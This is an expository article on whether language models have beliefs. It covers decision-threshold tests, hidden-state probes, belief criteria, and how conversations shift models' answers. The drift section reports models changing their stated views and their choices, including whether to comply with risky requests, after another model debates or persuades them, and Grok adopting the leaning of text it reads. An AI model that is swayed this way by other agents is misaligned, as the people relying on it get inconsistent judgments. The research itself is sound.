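| Bet | Win 4 points if the patient is ill, lose 1 if not | 4p > 1 − p |
| Error cost | Missing a case costs 4 times as much as a needless screening | 4p > 1 − p |

The bet is worth 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 0.2. With the error penalties, the average penalty is 4p for not screening and 1 − p for screening, so screening is again better when p is above 0.2. In general, a bet at r to 1 and an r-fold error penalty both give a threshold of 1/(r + 1). The other groups used r = 2, 9 and 19, for thresholds of 33.3%, 10% and 5%.

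A model that assigns a 30% chance to the patient being ill should therefore answer yes to all three prompts in the table, and no to all three versions with a threshold of 33.3%. This holds whether or not the 30% estimate is accurate.

### Predicting the answers

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to most of the cases and tested it on the rest. For each test case, they estimated z from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then estimated z from the decisions alone and used it to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5.

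The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Their chance of saying yes rose only weakly with z, whereas the most capable models almost always said no below a cutoff and yes above it.

Size alone may not explain this trend. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026), which used a different test, found that further training on code and mathematics made models more consistent, but larger size alone did not.

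For the best models in the study, one stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other answers combined. Suppose that z predicts a model's decisions with a concordance of 0.90 when it is estimated from all the other answers, and 0.87 when it is estimated from the stated probability alone. Guessing gives 0.50, so the stated probability recovers 0.37/0.40, or about 92%, of the improvement over guessing. The actual share was above 90% for these models. A tester who can ask such a model only one question about its belief should ask for a probability. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary.

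Smolin and Wilder also gave each case a second hidden number, which a model might need if it had one attitude when describing a patient and another when deciding what to do. The extra number hardly improved the predictions for any model in any domain. It should have helped if the models had often rated some patients as low-risk while acting as though they were high-risk, and had done the opposite for others. For the strongest models, the evidence therefore favours an ordinary degree of belief with some noise in the output over mixed dispositions.

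The prompts can't show whether that belief is relative to a question, because all the prompts in a domain concern the same yes/no event. They vary the payoffs and the form of the answer but barely change the partition, so they could not have revealed the failures of additivity that appear when testers merge or split the options.

The game Werewolf would be a good test case. In one game, two of the eight players are werewolves, one has turned out to be an ordinary villager, and the model sees the game from the position of another innocent player. Both werewolves are among the remaining six, so the probabilities it gives for each of them being a werewolf should add up to 2. A tester could ask about each player, about pairs of players and about the whole group, and check whether a single set of probabilities predicts all the answers.

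### What a constant offset can hide

Concordance can be high even when a model's answers to the three versions of a choice conflict. Suppose a model has a cutoff of 0.20 when the prompt gives error costs and 0.35 when it offers the equivalent bet. Four patients have z values of 0.10, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.50. The model screens the last three but accepts the bet only on the last. Its answers conflict for the middle two patients, yet z ranks the patients perfectly in both versions. The formula fits a separate α to each prompt, so it allows for the different cutoffs.

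Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the fitted cutoffs with the ones the prompts called for. GPT-5.6 Terra's cutoffs were close to correct in all three versions, while those of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were further off. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice in another form. The strongest models showed little difference between versions.

They also ran a stricter test in which α and β had to be the same for all three versions:

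ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = α + β · (ln[z / (1 − z)] − ln[τ / (1 − τ)])

Here τ is the threshold that the prompt implies. The researchers fitted the formula to two of the three versions, or two of the three domains, and used it to predict answers in the third. An offset peculiar to one version would now cause prediction errors. The predictions still accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation in the most capable models' answers, but they were considerably worse for the weaker models.

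A weaker model with a constant offset still has something like a degree of belief, since its answers to every version rise and fall with the same number, but it lacks a reliable way to turn that number into a choice. An aversion to betting would produce a similar offset, and Smolin and Wilder leave open whether such effects are irrational. Models may also weigh outcomes by their own preferences. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the user's.

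Alternatively, the payoffs may change the belief itself. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from a failure to apply the payoffs in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They gave six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families 200 cases, such as a student who might drop out. They first asked for the probability five times without mentioning any decision, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave the same evidence with costs attached and asked for both a probability and an action. The cost of offering a student extra support has no bearing on whether the student will drop out, so the probability should stay the same.

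Random sampling would produce some change anyway. If σ_C is the standard deviation of the probability stated with the decision, and σ_A that of a single earlier answer, the average change for a model with a perfectly stable belief is

floor = √(2/π) · √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

If both standard deviations are 5 percentage points, the floor is about 4.4 points. An average change of 10 points would then leave an excess of √(10² − 4.4²), or about 9 points, because independent sources of variation add as squares.

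The small models both changed their stated probabilities when costs appeared and chose actions that conflicted with the probabilities in the same reply. Yamin and colleagues then trained each model to keep its own original probability and pick the action that followed from it. This made the models much more coherent, even on subjects and descriptions of the costs that the training had not covered. Since the models learned no new probabilities from outside, much of the incoherence seems to have come from how they used their estimates rather than how they formed them.

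The strong models' consistency may also depend on reasoning before every answer, which lets a model write down a probability, work out the threshold and compare the two. The bets were in points with no payout, and the decisions about medical tests involved no real patients. The results are therefore good evidence that a strong model arrives at similar estimates each time and applies them correctly, but weaker evidence of what it would do when it acts without first making an estimate.

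### Looking for belief inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can settle what a model believes. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive money and may not be motivated by it. However, researchers can read all of an open model's hidden states, alter them and observe the effects.

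The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that learns to classify statements as true or false from the model's hidden states. The simplest kind finds a direction in the space of hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that classified clear truths and lies with 94% accuracy from the 12th layer of Llama-3-8B. Such a model may still contain the information needed for the right answer when it gives a wrong one.

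A probe can succeed without finding a belief, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for belief, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where we would expect the model to have true beliefs |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, and stays the same when a sentence is reworded |
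| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works across subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output |

Accuracy alone is too weak a test of a probe because other properties coincide with truth in any test set of settled facts. The probe might have learned to detect what most people accept, or what is easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had scored over 80% on common facts with negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to 40–60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

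Coherence alone has a similar weakness. What most Westerners believe is also fairly consistent, so a probe based only on consistency could pick that up instead. Uniformity helps with both problems, but one study found that the direction separating true from false sentences about cities differed between positive and negative wordings. Use is the hardest to test because a liar and an honest speaker can both benefit from the same true belief but will produce different text from it.

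In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria. They found strong accuracy in large models and only moderate coherence. A probe trained on varied data found a direction that worked consistently across subjects, and pushing the hidden states along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. The results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads, the components that carry information between places in the text. They concluded that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

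Coherence is the criterion most relevant to changes of wording, and it got the weakest result. The evidence for use should also be read cautiously, because pushing hidden states in some direction may change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction.

Removing the direction is a better test of whether the model relies on it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) did this with Minerva-7B, on 25 prompts that the model answered wrongly even though another decoding method could detect the right answer inside it. Removing the probe's direction never restored the right answer, which is unsurprising because weakening the truth signal isn't an obvious way to make a model more truthful. More tellingly, the removal changed the output in only three cases, no more than removing a direction for an unrelated word did. By contrast, removing the direction for the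 wrong answer restored the right one in 11 cases. The probe had found a difference between true and false statements that had little effect on Minerva's replies.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. Its probes could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones while the model was producing them, but they did predict whether the model would later retract an answer. Pushing the hidden states toward "correct" made retraction less likely. The signal influenced behaviour as a belief would, but it didn't track the truth on these questions and could conflict with what the model said when asked to verify the same answer. A representation that meets one criterion for belief may thus fail another, and neither probe result alone identifies a belief that guides all of a model's answers.

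### The model or the conversation

An ordinary language model doesn't carry a change of view from one conversation to the next, as a person usually would, because conversations leave its parameters unchanged. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, asks whether the believer is the underlying model, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the model with an entire conversation in its context. If two prompts produce characters with opposite opinions, the disagreement might show that one believer is incoherent, or the model might be simulating two believers.

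Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that probe readings can depend heavily on the conversation. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, they found a direction in the model's internal representations that separated factual from non-factual answers to basic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers. Within a few turns, the probe classified false answers as factual and true answers as non-factual.

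The original probe may only have detected which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained another probe on both normal and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to track the facts in both. They tested it on conversations in which a model discussed its own consciousness or came to describe itself as a god. Over the conversation, the readings for general facts stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about its topic reversed. For example, the probe might at first class "no" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences) and later class "yes" as factual.

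The reversal also happened when Gemma only processed a script that another model had written. When the script was an argument between two models, the readings swung back and forth. A science fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be representing what is true for the role it is playing. If so, the general facts are more likely to be beliefs of the model, while the claims about consciousness are more likely to be beliefs of a character in one conversation.

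Answers also differ between conversations that start with identical text, since a model may reason differently each time. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain. They asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 25 answers per case. About half the variance among those answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the other half from differences between answers that followed the same piece.

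If a patient's 25 probabilities had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, holding the reasoning fixed would reduce it to about 7. That is a substantial effect, but the calculation ignores differences between patients. A model could put one patient at around 5% and another at around 60% every time, with its reasoning accounting for half of the small variation around each figure. "About half" therefore refers to the variation in a single patient's probabilities, not to the share of the model's belief that comes from the conversation.

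Smolin and Wilder tested how much different runs have in common by using the answers from one piece of reasoning to predict those from another. The predictions were still better than guessing, which suggests that different runs of a model tend to share beliefs about a case. Predictions were generally better, sometimes by a lot, when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning. Part of that improvement could come from the model sticking to a conclusion it had already written, even though the instructions had not asked it to commit to a number.

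Opinion surveys show a related effect. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, asked ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, each survey question five times and scored the agreement between repeats from 0 to 1. When the models reasoned before answering, the score fell in nine of the ten, by 0.01 to 0.04. GPT-4o's score, for example, fell from 0.92 to 0.90. Reasoning gives a model more opportunities to think differently on each repeat, and opinion questions may have no correct answer for the different lines of reasoning to converge on.

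### Drift over long conversations

A long conversation can change a model's answers far more than a paragraph of its own reasoning. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned models about moral dilemmas and about whether to comply with risky requests. They then had a second model debate each one or try to persuade it, and asked the questions again. They recorded the view a model stated and the action it chose, such as which software tool to use for a task. A separate model judged which view the action implied. The table shows how often the stated views and the actions changed. In the last two columns, the persuader relied on factual information.

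| Model | Debate: stated view | Debate: action | Persuasion: stated view | Persuasion: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

GPT-5 changed its stated views more often than its actions, while Claude changed its actions more often. If both measures covered the same issues, GPT-5 must have changed its stated view but not its action on at least 29% of them after persuasion, and Claude must have changed its action but not its stated view on at least 15% after a debate. In longer tests with these two models, most changes in stated views came in the first few rounds, while changes in action kept growing as the conversation went on.

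These figures count any change of answer, including those that would have occurred if the tester had asked again. The gaps between statements and actions could also reflect differences between the two tests, since a model's use of a tool may be a poor measure of its moral view. Still, a single degree of belief, gradually shifted by the conversation, would not easily explain why one model changed its statements more than its actions while another did the reverse. Mixed dispositions describe the results better, provided that both tests concern the same question.

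Changing one's mind after hearing good arguments is reasonable, so it matters what changed the models' answers. Geng and colleagues also had models read long political texts and then answer survey questions. Grok 4 changed its stated view on 27.2% of the questions. In a smaller test with three conservative texts and ten topics, it changed 90% of its answers. When Geng and colleagues removed up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each topic, Grok still changed between 83% and 90% of its answers. When it read only the removed sentences, it changed between 77% and 90%.

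The change still occurred when either the most relevant sentences or the rest of the text was removed. Grok may have matched its answers to the political leaning of whatever text it was given, much as Gemma's readings followed the role in a script. However, the method found related sentences by similarity of meaning, so it could have left in an argument that bears on a topic without resembling it.

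Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, gave 21 open models a list of 100 statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and then asked whether real facts were true, false or neither. With the list, the models often stopped calling true more than half of the statements they had accepted without it. Lists about well-known fictional places and things generally led to fewer retractions. A model may reasonably take the list as a sign that the questions are about an invented world, so these retractions are weak evidence that it no longer believes real facts, such as that Surat is in India.

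### Graded belief stability

Two beliefs can be equally strong on their own but differ in how well they survive alongside other claims. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief about Oslo is more fragile because the model hasn't ruled out a conflicting claim.

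They adapt an idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, on which a belief should remain probable given anything else that the believer doesn't reject. Let X be the set of statements that a model either believes or has no view on, leaving out the belief P itself. The graded stability of P is

γ(P) = (number of x in X for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements in X)

where t is the threshold for belief. If X contains 200 statements and P stays above the threshold given 176 of them, its stability is 0.88.

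Dies and colleagues measured the probabilities with probes. To measure Pr(P | x), they applied the probe to the hidden states for a sentence of the form "Given x, P". They tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and averaged the stability of each model's beliefs across three domains.

| Domain | Median of the models' average stability |
|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.88 |
| Uses of medicines | 0.71 |
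| Definitions of words | 0.74 |

Most of the statements are unrelated, and learning an unrelated statement should leave a belief unchanged, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean that 29% of other statements give the model a reason to doubt what a medicine is for. Part of the shortfall comes from how the method treats doubt about the other statement, x. The probe divides its probability among "true", "false" and "neither", and "Given x, P" counts as neither when x is false. Suppose a model gives the belief P a 0.9 probability of being true and an unrelated x a 0.3 probability of being false. "Given x, P" is then true with a probability of only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. With a threshold of 0.7, the belief would count as lost, although learning x would leave its probability at 0.9.

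Dies and colleagues tried a second method, which divides out the "neither" cases. Its scores were mostly close to 1, but the two methods ranked beliefs in broadly similar ways. The researchers therefore recommend relying on the ranking more than on the scores, and note that the scores for each domain depend on which other statements the test included.

The ranking contains information that belief strength doesn't. Belief strength typically predicted less than half of the variation in stability, and the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models. To see whether this affected behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of similar strength but different stability and had a user challenge the model three times about each. The model's confidence in its first answer moved more for the less stable belief in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain. The difference was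 typically only 1 to 3 percentage points, and it was clearly above zero in just 11 combinations.

The challenges expressed disagreement but didn't supply any of the statements in X, so a close match was unlikely. They also can't show whether a model was right to change its answer, since even a false belief that no evidence could shift would have a stability of 1.
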